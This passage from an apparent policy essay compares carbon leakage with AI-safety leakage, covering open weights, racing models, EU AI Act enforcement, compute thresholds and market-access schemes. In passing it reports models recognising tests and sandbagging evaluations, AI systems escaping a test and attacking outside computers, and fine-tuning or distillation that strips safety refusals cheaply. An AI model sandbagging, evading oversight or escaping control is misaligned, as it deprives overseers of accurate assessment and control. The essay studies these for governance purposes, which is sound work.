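Published weights are the easiest knowledge to copy, because a follower can start from the finished model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A rule that made constrained developers keep their weights private would therefore cause another kind of negative leakage, by depriving others of a free starting point like the one Meta's LLaMA gave the Stanford researchers who built Alpaca.

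Withholding American open-weight models would have less effect now than it would have had in 2023, because Chinese developers also publish strong ones. If an American developer stops publishing, a start-up in Brazil can download GLM-5.2 instead. Whether that switch is harmful depends on how the two models compare in safety, much as the carbon effect of losing a steel order to a foreign producer depends on the emissions of the foreign furnace. The switch requires no new training, and a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own.

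However, open weights allow a cheaper kind of risky development. Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues (2024) removed a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did the same to a closed model through OpenAI's paid customisation service, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent this if a company offers such a service.

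Replacing the output of a closed steelworks requires another plant, which emits carbon for every tonne of steel it makes. But one person who strips the safeguards from a published AI model can share the result with everyone at almost no cost. A measure of leakage that counts large training runs would miss such changes, as would the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models.

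### How safety methods spread

Better safety methods that developers invent under a safety rule could spread to developers the rule doesn't cover, just as clean technology developed under a carbon price can spread to countries without one. The clearest example so far of a safety method spreading is training from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Companies around the world adopted this method without being required to, because it makes chatbots more useful as well as less offensive.

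That example also shows which methods are likely to spread. A rival will want a technique that makes a model more reliable, for commercial reasons. But if a technique only adds time and expense, such as two months of testing whether a model can help with weapons, a rival has no more reason to adopt it than an unregulated steel mill has to buy an expensive clean furnace. A safety rule might still make such testing less expensive by creating demand for testing companies and standard tools, which unconstrained developers could then use too.

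Some evidence suggests that company policies spread. Gomes, citing the International AI Safety Report, notes that the number of companies publishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI more than doubled during 2025. But publishing a framework takes little effort and is weak evidence that a company would delay a profitable model to follow it.

Copying the leader's answers doesn't reliably copy its safeguards. A follower chooses which questions to ask and which answers to keep, so it can collect thousands of solutions to programming problems and discard every refusal.

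### How rivals respond to a slower leader

A developer that slows down could change its rivals' pace even if no customers, chips or ideas moved between them. Rivals might hurry because they see a chance to take the lead, or take more care because they feel less pressure.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) uses a model to show how competition can reduce safety. Each team has a fixed skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a catastrophe. Taking precautions slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival.

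If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can choose a safety level of up to

lead in skill ÷ enmity

without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.5. This would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The paper doesn't examine a rule that binds only one team, but adding such a rule to the model is simple:

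| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8, for the leader only | Rival | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1, for the leader only | Rival | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8, for both | Leader | 1 | 0% |

A moderate rule for the leader alone increases the risk. The rival takes over, and because it is less skilled, it has to take more risk to win than the leader did, so leakage exceeds 100%. A very strict rule for the leader alone reduces the risk, because the rival can win while being fairly careful. When the rule covers both, the rival can't take enough risk to catch up, so the leader can be fully careful and still win.

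The exact percentages are meaningless because they follow from invented values for the lead and enmity. The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that skill never changes, so it leaves out copying. It is useful because it shows that the same motives can produce either response, depending on how far ahead the leader is and how strict the rule is.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), an economic model of competition between inventors, Harris and Vickers found that competitors try hardest when they are close together, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. Applied to AI, the model implies that a rule narrowing a developer's lead would speed up its rival at first. If the constrained developer then fell far behind, the new leader would have less reason to hurry. A government could therefore mistake the rival's initial acceleration for a permanent effect.

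The rival might also not respond at all. The MIRI team expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and "continue development as before". This would not be leakage, but the pause would still fail if its purpose was to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

Companies have reacted to faster rivals. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That April, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, so that it could adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This suggests that pressure from a rival can weaken a developer's precautions. Less pressure would not necessarily strengthen them, since a company might use the time to extend its lead, and no one has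 observed a frontier developer slowing down because a competitor did.

### What it would take to measure AI leakage

Even perfect data on the June withdrawal wouldn't give us a leakage rate. The order stopped Anthropic from selling two models it had already trained, and nothing suggests that the company cancelled any training as a result. The rate's denominator is the amount of risky development avoided, which could therefore be close to zero.

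A better test would be a rule that delays some developers' training and takes rivals by surprise. Researchers could then compare the rivals most likely to benefit with those least likely to, before and after the rule, as economists did with companies inside and outside the EU's emissions trading system. They would need:

- the dates and compute of large training runs at every frontier developer, including cancelled runs and those for models that stay inside the company
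- records of which customers changed supplier, what they spent and which model they used instead
- sales and rental prices of AI chips, with the identity of whoever took over any that a constrained developer gave up
- estimates of how much each follower learned from other developers' models
- the same tests of dangerous abilities on every model, including modified copies of open-weight ones.

Some of the data needed to measure this leakage exists. Card companies record payments, cloud companies meter compute, and AI developers can see patterns of questions that may indicate distillation. But most of this data is confidential, and Chinese developers have little reason to share theirs with American researchers. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusual company could determine a study's result.

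Time may be a more practical unit than the number of training runs. Researchers could estimate when each developer would have reached a dangerous ability without the rule, and compare that with when it actually did. If a rule delayed the constrained developers by six months and led an unconstrained one to reach the ability one month sooner, the leakage rate would be 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. In the earlier example, where a three-month delay also delayed a follower that relied on copying by three months, the rate would be −100%.

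## Market-access conditions for AI and what they would have to measure

The European Union sets safety conditions for selling advanced AI models in its market, wherever their developers trained them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to take a model off that market, but so far it has only sent developers questions. Researchers have proposed stricter conditions, such as banning AI services from countries with weak rules or refusing to sell those countries chips. All of these schemes need a way to tell dangerous development from safe, but AI has no unit that measures danger as well as tonnes of CO2 measure the climate harm from making steel. A shareholder in AI companies can't impose such conditions at all, because it doesn't control access to any market.

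### How the EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act imposes the same duties on any company that places a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on the EU market, whether the company is based in Paris, California or Hangzhou. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026, in Chinese) warned Chinese readers that the rules cover companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to Europe or if organisations there use the output.

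The EU AI Act requires developers to document their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations.

The copyright rule has much the same purpose as CBAM. In a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles, the lawmakers wrote that no developer should gain a competitive advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere. If a French developer had to pay €50 million to train on a collection of books, while a rival could legally train on them for free in another country and still sell its model in France, the French developer would have a reason to train abroad too. The Act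 tries to remove that reason by holding both to EU copyright standards. But a recital can't create a duty on its own, and lawyers disagree about how far EU copyright law can govern copying done in another country.

An importer of high-emission steel can pay the CBAM charge and still sell in the EU, but the AI Act offers no such option, so a developer has to comply, stay out of the market or risk a penalty. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

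The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems escaped their control and attacked other organisations' computers (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). In November it sent both companies further questions (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By then it had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model.

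Three months is a short time for a new regulator, and the questions may lead to penalties later, but the Commission has few people to check the answers. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file the report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

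These incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing before it goes on sale (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that its application to unreleased models is unclear.

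The answer matters for leakage because, if the Commission is right, a developer that wants European customers has to take care during training, even if it trains in Texas. If Gori's doubts are justified, the developer may have to take care only with what it sells. Either way, a developer that never sells in Europe can ignore the Act.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* sets out a scheme that puts pressure on governments as well as companies. In it, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization, which would work as follows:

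1. Participating countries agree on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation audits each country's laws and how well its regulator enforces them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Certified countries ban imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, if any of that AI comes from an uncertified country.
4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
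5. After some years, a country has to have both bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Punishing another country is expensive and damages relations, so each government would rather leave it to others. Under this scheme the ban applies automatically, and a government that exempts a friendly country risks losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that this would make the agreement harder to launch. If a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could fall back to a weaker form or collapse.

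Under the proposal, a certified country's law might require developers to hold a licence for any training run above, for example, 10^24 operations. Data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent those chips to unlicensed developers. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so that companies' secrets stay within the country. The scheme leaves out military AI because its designers expect agreement on that to be slower. A country could therefore hold a certificate while its military trained a model more dangerous than any civilian one.

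The closest carbon counterpart is a climate club, but a climate club charges outsiders a tariff of a few percent, while this proposal would exclude them. As with the American aviation ratings, a careful company would lose access because of its government's failings. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, three of the proposal's designers, suggests that it could begin with a few major countries. If those included the United States and China, few developers could do without access to the members' markets. If they didn't, the import ban would have little effect on the developers that matter most, which already have large home markets.

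### Withholding chips

A ban on imports gives a developer no reason to change if it doesn't want to export. Chips are a better target in that case, since every frontier developer needs them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Each country's government could let developers build up large stocks of chips only if they accepted oversight.

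To enforce this, officials would give each chip a unique identity, record who owns it, and visit data centres at random to check that it is still there. Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Many steps in the supply chain have 1 to 3 suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

CBAM has no equivalent to an agreement to withhold chips, since the EU doesn't withhold iron ore from countries with dirty steelworks. The nearest precedent in environmental policy is the Montreal Protocol's ban on exporting CFCs to countries outside the treaty. Like that ban, a chip agreement gives its members power only while outsiders can't make the product themselves. It also depends on a few governments, such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could do a great deal by refusing to supply chips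 or chipmaking machines. Brazil, for example, has no comparable supply to withhold.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence worldwide. To put pressure on countries that don't join, members would deny them advanced chips and ban AI services developed there. The team argues that without the ban, developers outside the agreement could cut corners on safety and undercut those inside it, and the owners of the outside developers would then lobby their governments not to join. Like CBAM, the import ban would protect domestic sales but not exports.

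The team would also reward countries that joined. They could use the members' computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help, much as the ozone fund helped developing countries replace CFCs. Carbon policy has no counterpart to the final stages of the team's enforcement plan, in which members could sabotage or seize the hardware of a country close to building superintelligence.

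### Permits for training runs

Christoph's compute permits, by contrast, resemble the EU's emissions trading system. A developer would need

permits = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10^25 operations and a permit for 10^24 operations costs $1 million. A developer with strong safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.8 and pays $40 million. One with weak safeguards gets a multiplier of 2 and pays $100 million, so it would save money by improving its safeguards enough to get the 0.8 multiplier if that cost less than $60 million. Regulators would check developers at random and increase the penalties for repeat offenders. Christoph also suggests that countries could recognise one another's audits, and that money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that lack them.

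Christoph doesn't describe a border charge, but one could require a foreign developer that had trained a model without permits to buy them before selling it, just as a steel importer buys CBAM certificates. The developer could deduct any permits it had already bought in another country.

A border charge is hard to set for AI because developers train a model once and then sell it any number of times. A steel importer's bill grows with each tonne, but a developer charged $100 million for a model would owe the same amount whether it had one customer or a hundred million. If it earned only $30 million a year in a country, it might leave rather than pay. The country could instead charge in proportion to its share of the developer's worldwide sales, so a country with 5% of sales would charge $5 million. Developers would then have a reason to report their sales in whichever country had the lowest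 charge, as multinationals already do with their profits.

The proposals differ in what they withhold and from whom:

| Proposal | Condition | Who has to meet it | Nearest environmental counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Access to markets and chips | The government | Climate club |
| Belfield | Access to chips | The government, then each developer | Ban on CFC exports |
| MIRI team | Access to markets, chips and shared computing | The government | Montreal Protocol, with its fund |
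| Christoph | A permit for each large training run | The developer | Emissions trading |

### Compute as a measure of risk

CBAM is workable because officials can measure tonnes of CO2 and every tonne does the same damage. They can measure training compute too, by counting chips and reading electricity meters. But a run of 10^25 operations might produce a weather model or a model that writes malicious software, and the danger doesn't rise in proportion to the compute.

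Most of the proposals therefore use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Belfield explains that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training a model, but often learn what it can do only afterwards. A compute threshold works like CBAM's exemption for companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year. It determines who has to report, but what they owe depends on other measurements.

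Compute has become less reliable even as a filter. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), who calls this really bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute. A reply to that post points out that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them.

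A condition that applied only above 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in 2023, would have missed most of Anthropic's models in 2026. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them, but it would also catch GPT-4, which Belfield puts at about 2 × 10^25 operations and which is far less capable than those models. A regulator using compute alone could not distinguish a model from 2023 from one several generations ahead of it.

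A fixed compute threshold will miss more dangerous systems as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every six months. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in a year and about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the EU's threshold. To keep catching it, regulators would have to lower the threshold, as Trager and colleagues recognise. But Belfield expects thresholds to rise, so that only the few largest training runs face scrutiny. That would eventually let everyone else build what was dangerous a few years earlier, whereas lowering the threshold would cover more and more companies, including many with no bad intentions and little legal staff.

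Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. A small training run is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless. Controlling chips can still be useful. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments and for running AI assistants as well as for the final training run. A developer with few chips would probably also improve its algorithms more slowly.

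### Measuring models and developers directly

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss falls as its predictions improve. Developers could agree not to go below a set loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss captures improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan explains, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and add dangerous skills afterwards. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so regulators would need every developer to use the same secret sample.

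Tests of what a finished model can do measure something closer to the harm itself. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or compare how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without its help. The results are harder to use at a border than a verifier's report on a furnace's emissions. A model that fails might have succeeded with a more skilled tester and better software. The developer could also train it to do badly on the tests, or the model might recognise a test and behave differently. There is also no accepted way to weigh one skill against another, so if one model is slightly better at cyberattacks and another at biology, regulators can't say which should face the higher charge, or whether both should be kept out of the market.

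Regulators can also check the developer's conduct, including whether it tests a model before using it internally, how well it protects the weights, and whether people supervise AI agents that work on its systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic has published its own figures, and it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps are useful, but border conditions are needed most for companies that don't volunteer for inspection.

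Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to check the way AI companies divide their compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took, and then publish the share of compute used to make models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a developer with a million chips could still hide 60,000 of them, enough for a serious secret project.

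Companies would also argue about what to count. A developer could describe work on a stronger model as product development or safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting capabilities work does more harm than wrongly counting other work. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That would be hard to evade, but the company would have no way to use spare compute on safety.

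| Measure | What officials would check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CO2 | Fuel, ore and electricity used | Little, if the plant's records are honest |
| Training compute | Chips, meters and cloud bills | Better algorithms, and what the model is for |
| Pretraining loss | Predictions on an agreed text | Skills added in later training |
| Test results | What the model does in trials | Skills that testers fail to bring out |
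| Developer conduct | Logs, security and staff interviews | Secret projects and careless work behind good paperwork |

Regulators would do best to combine compute, tests and inspections, using compute to identify which models to examine, tests to look for dangerous abilities, and inspections to judge whether the developer can manage them. They would then admit or refuse each model, as with a new medicine, rather than charge a price per unit, as a border carbon adjustment does. The drawback is that a developer would have no further reason to improve after passing inspection, whereas a steel mill saves money for every tonne of CO2 it cuts.

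### A default for a developer that discloses nothing

When a steel mill doesn't report its emissions, the EU assumes a high figure and charges for that amount. A compute-permit scheme could do the same. In the earlier example, a developer with strong safeguards paid $40 million for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. If it disclosed nothing, officials might assume 2 × 10^26 operations and the highest multiplier and charge it $400 million, so most developers would choose to disclose.

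Officials would have to base such a figure on outside estimates, which can be very inaccurate. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Overestimates matter little if the aim is to penalize companies for not disclosing. But they would hurt a small company that adapted another developer's open-weight model and has no records of how it was trained, just as CBAM's default values hurt a low-emission mill that can't afford a verifier.

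The bigger objection to a charge is that some developers would pay it. The EU has no reason to complain if a dirty mill pays for more CO2 than it emits, but if a developer pays $400 million to sell a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the money doesn't make anyone safer. For the gravest risks, regulators should therefore refuse market access by default to developers that don't report.

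Regulators needn't rely entirely on the developer to learn what a model can do. If the model is already on sale elsewhere, they can buy access and test it themselves, which they can't do with a foreign steelworks' emissions. These tests wouldn't show how well the company guards its weights or what unreleased models it is using.

The AI Act has no default value. Euractiv reports that a developer that ignores a formal request can receive a second request and then a fine. This gives an honest but slow company time to answer, but it also lets a developer with something to hide keep selling its model in the meantime, unless the Commission uses its power to restrict the model.

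### Ways round the conditions

Suppose the EU bars a model from an uncertified country, but a company in Dublin sells software that sends contracts to that model over the internet and returns summaries, without telling its customers which model it uses. This is like importing steel shelves to avoid the carbon charge on steel. However, a customs officer can weigh the steel in a shelf, while a summary usually carries no sign of which model wrote it.

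Trager and colleagues suggest chain-of-custody audits, which the timber trade uses because certified and uncertified wood look the same. Where a timber auditor follows each step from the forest to the shop, an AI auditor would check the Dublin company's invoices and network records. Such audits would work best on large companies with a lot to lose. Staff and business partners may also report abuses, and Mätzler notes that the EU's AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

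Audits are unrealistic for products that AI only helped to make. If a Brazilian carmaker used the barred model to design a door hinge, no inspection of the car would reveal it. The members of the Montreal Protocol dropped a similar ban after their experts advised against testing circuit boards for traces of CFC solvent. An AI ban would probably have to be limited to services and products that run a model.

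Developers can also evade a ban by renaming a model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned Soares that a company under investigation can say it has shut down one model and is using another. A third party could take a barred open-weight model, train it a little more and sell it as its own. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Regulators with access to the weights can often tell that one model descends from another, so a ban should cover the named model and its descendants.

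Distillation is harder to trace, because the new model shares no weights with the larger one and training it may take far less compute than the threshold. CBAM handles the equivalent problem in steel by including the emissions from making the iron. A compute rule could likewise count the larger model's training, provided the developer admits using that model. Developers might also split a large run between several data centres. Trager and colleagues propose that data centres report their customers' training runs so that regulators can add up the parts.

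When a model's weights are free to download, there may be no sale to forbid. The EU can punish companies that build products on the model and press websites to remove the files, but it can't recall the copies on people's own computers. A model's failure to meet market rules also won't deter someone who wants to use it for a crime, so market conditions are weakest against the users who worry regulators most.

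AI developers can also do the equivalent of resource shuffling, by selling a heavily restricted version of a model in Europe and selling the unrestricted version at home or keeping it for their own research. A steel company needs two furnaces to do this, but a developer can make both versions from one training run by adding filters and a little extra training. European users would be better protected, but the riskier version would stay in use elsewhere.

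How much a market-access condition changes conduct abroad depends on the stage of development it covers. If the EU requires a model to refuse questions about weapons, the developer can add the refusals for Europe alone. But if the EU requires the developer to secure the model's weights and test for dangerous abilities during training, the developer has to do so for the run that produces every version, unless it pays for a separate run for Europe. Regulators who want to influence conduct abroad should therefore put their conditions on training. They could also apply them to all of a developer's models, including those it doesn't sell in Europe, although the developer could respond by moving its riskier work into another company. Certifying countries rather than developers would close that gap, because a certified country's regulator would have to supervise both companies.

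### Whether trade law allows it

Trager and colleagues think that import bans and chip controls could comply with World Trade Organization rules. The organization's treaties on goods and services let members restrict trade to protect life and health, or their essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A member relying on the health exception would have to show that its measure was necessary. A panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was available.

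Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important enough to justify restricting trade, but the other parts of the test are harder to pass because a ban on a whole country's AI also excludes its careful developers. Their government could argue that testing each model would restrict less trade and protect people just as well. Without a good measure of risk, the banning country would struggle to disprove this. The AI Act is easier to defend, since it holds European and foreign developers to the same standard one model at a time. An international standard would strengthen the case for a ban, but governments haven't yet agreed on one for frontier AI.

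### What a shareholder can and can't impose

A government with a large market can deny a developer customers, and a government that controls part of the chip supply can deny it hardware. A public investment fund that owns shares in some developers can do neither, and often it can't bind even the companies it invests in. A fund with 5% of the votes can question the managers and propose resolutions, but the other shareholders can outvote it. To make safety tests compulsory, the fund needs either control of the company or a contract that the company accepted in return for the investment.

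The fund's bargaining power depends on how easily the developer can raise money elsewhere. Suppose a developer wants to raise $5 billion, and the fund will buy the new shares only if the developer spends three months testing each model before release. Other investors would buy the same shares without conditions for 4% less, so refusing the fund's offer would cost the developer $200 million. If the developer expects to lose more than that in sales because of the testing, it will refuse. When investors are eager to buy AI shares, the discount may be close to zero, and then the fund can impose only conditions that cost the developer almost nothing.

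A fund's threat to sell shares it already owns is weaker still. The company received its money when it first issued the shares, and a sale passes the votes to someone who may care less about safety. A very large sale could lower the share price and make the company's next round of fundraising more expensive, but the fund would bear much of that loss.

The fund also has no border where it can charge an unconstrained rival or turn it away. If it controlled a data-centre company, it could try to create a border by having that company rent chips only to developers that run the same tests. This would be a private version of Belfield's proposal, and it would fail if other data centres had spare chips. If several companies agreed to refuse a rival, they could also break competition law.

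A shareholder may, however, see and control more of what happens within the companies it can bind than a customs officer could. A contract can cover every version of the models a company sells, as well as models it never sells, so the company gains nothing by keeping the riskier version at home. The fund can also require its companies to try out the measurements a border condition would need, such as compute logs and outside tests, and to publish what they learn about cost and errors.

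A government could then demand the same of every developer that sells in its market. That government may also own the fund, but its power over rival developers would come from its laws and the size of its market. A small country whose fund owns 5% of an American developer can't keep that developer's competitors out of the United States.

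## Where the comparison between carbon and AI fails

Not every difference between carbon and AI undermines the comparison. Careless rivals can make an AI safety rule backfire, just as dirty foreign steelworks can make a carbon price backfire, and small, independent AI risks add up much as tonnes of carbon do. The comparison fails when the danger depends on which developer is ahead, when one disaster would be final, or when a rule's benefit depends on how people use the time it buys. AI is also far easier to copy than steel, and some governments want it too badly for lost trade to deter them. In one respect AI is easier to control, at least for now, because only a few companies build frontier models and nearly all of them depend on the same chip suppliers.

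### Riskier rivals

The developers who escape a safety rule may be the ones who care least about safety. Suppose a rule makes constrained developers give up ten training runs of equal risk, and unconstrained developers replace three of them. If each replacement is *k* times as risky as the original, the rule removes 10 units of risk and adds 3*k*. It backfires if *k* is more than about 3.3. In general, a rule that only removes development backfires when

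replacement share > 1 ÷ *k*

| How risky unconstrained developers are (*k*) | Replacement share at which the rule backfires |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

The earlier leakage formula gives the same threshold for carbon, with the ratio of emission intensities in place of *k*. In the plant data that Clausing and colleagues used, making steel from ore emits about 2.7 times as much CO2 per tonne as making it in electric furnaces. If a country closed its electric furnaces and foreign mills replaced more than 37% of the output with steel made from ore, global emissions would rise.

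*k* varies for carbon too, but it could vary much more for AI, where nobody has measured it. A developer that never checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon might be 50 times as risky as one that does. If so, it would cancel the benefit by replacing just 2% of the lost development. But it might be no riskier if the checks don't work, or less risky if its models are too weak to help anyone.

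A rule that makes constrained developers safer can reduce total risk even if the projects it drives away become much riskier. Suppose developers run ten projects, each with a risk of 1. A testing requirement halves the risk of the projects that stay but drives two to unconstrained rivals, where each has a risk of *k*. Total risk goes from 10 to 8 × 0.5 + 2*k*, so the rule increases it only if *k* is above 3. If the rule drove away the same two projects without making the others safer, it would increase total risk whenever *k* was above 1.

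Developers outside a regulation can also become riskier without gaining any work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialists, the company can spend less on safety because it knows the specialists will have to make up the difference. The finished products can end up less safe than with no standard at all, and a regulator who looked only for work moving to other developers would miss this.

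### How risks add up

Unlike tonnes of CO2, probabilities of disaster can't be added together exactly. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% that addition would give.

| Developers | Sum of their risks | Chance of at least one disaster |
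|---|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Four at 2% | 8% | 7.8% |
| Four at 2.5% | 10% | 9.6% |

If a rule stops one developer, the total risk falls to 7.8%. If the other four then raise their risk slightly, to 2.5% each, the total returns to 9.6%, a leakage rate of 100%. Adding the individual risks gives almost the same totals, so a regulator can treat risks of this size much like tonnes of carbon.

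Adding up developers' risks is misleading when the risks are large. Five developers at 20% each have a total risk of 67%, and removing one lowers it by only 8 points, to 59%, because another developer may cause a disaster anyway. If the rest of the industry has a 90% chance of causing one, eliminating a 20% risk lowers the total only from 92% to 90%. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a single reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of every country inside it. That is true if the project is nearly certain to cause a disaster, but if its risk is 10%, everyone else's caution still reduces the total risk by about nine-tenths as much as it would without the project.

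The developers' risks may not be independent either. If all five use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, they may all fail together or not at all. The total risk is then 2% whether there are five developers or four, so stopping one doesn't reduce it, and any extra risk the others take increases it.

The comparison with carbon fails more completely if only the leading system matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is. If the leader would take a 2% risk of disaster and its closest rival 5%, a rule that lets the rival win raises the total risk from 2% to 5%, even if no customer changes supplier. If the rival would take a 1% risk, the same rule halves the total risk. In either case, the regulator would learn nothing useful from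 measuring how much development had moved.

If one AI system were powerful enough to stop anyone else from building another, the risk might not add up across developers the way carbon emissions add up across emitters. The risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons do add up, since a model a year behind the best can still help an attacker. AI may also have no single point at which it becomes dangerous. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C came to be treated as a cliff edge, although science had never described one. The essay suggests, though only as a hunch, that AI has no exact threshold either.

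Economic models differ on whether the other four developers would take more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize, where a disaster at any one would ruin them all. At first, each company puts half its compute into making its AI more capable, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If one company almost stops this work, its rivals cut their share to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. The model's figures imply that it would have fallen only to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at half, so leakage is negative.

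Holding all three companies to the same slow pace would cut the risk to 6%. One company's restraint achieves only 27% of that reduction. The rivals' response can also reverse. When one company slows down slightly, the others speed up if the winner's prize is less than three times what each company would keep anyway.

In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company that is behind always races, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. A follower already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a game, and found that being behind led them to take more risks. A rule that narrowed the leader's advantage might therefore make its rivals more careful, although players in a game may not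 behave as companies do.

### What a delay is worth

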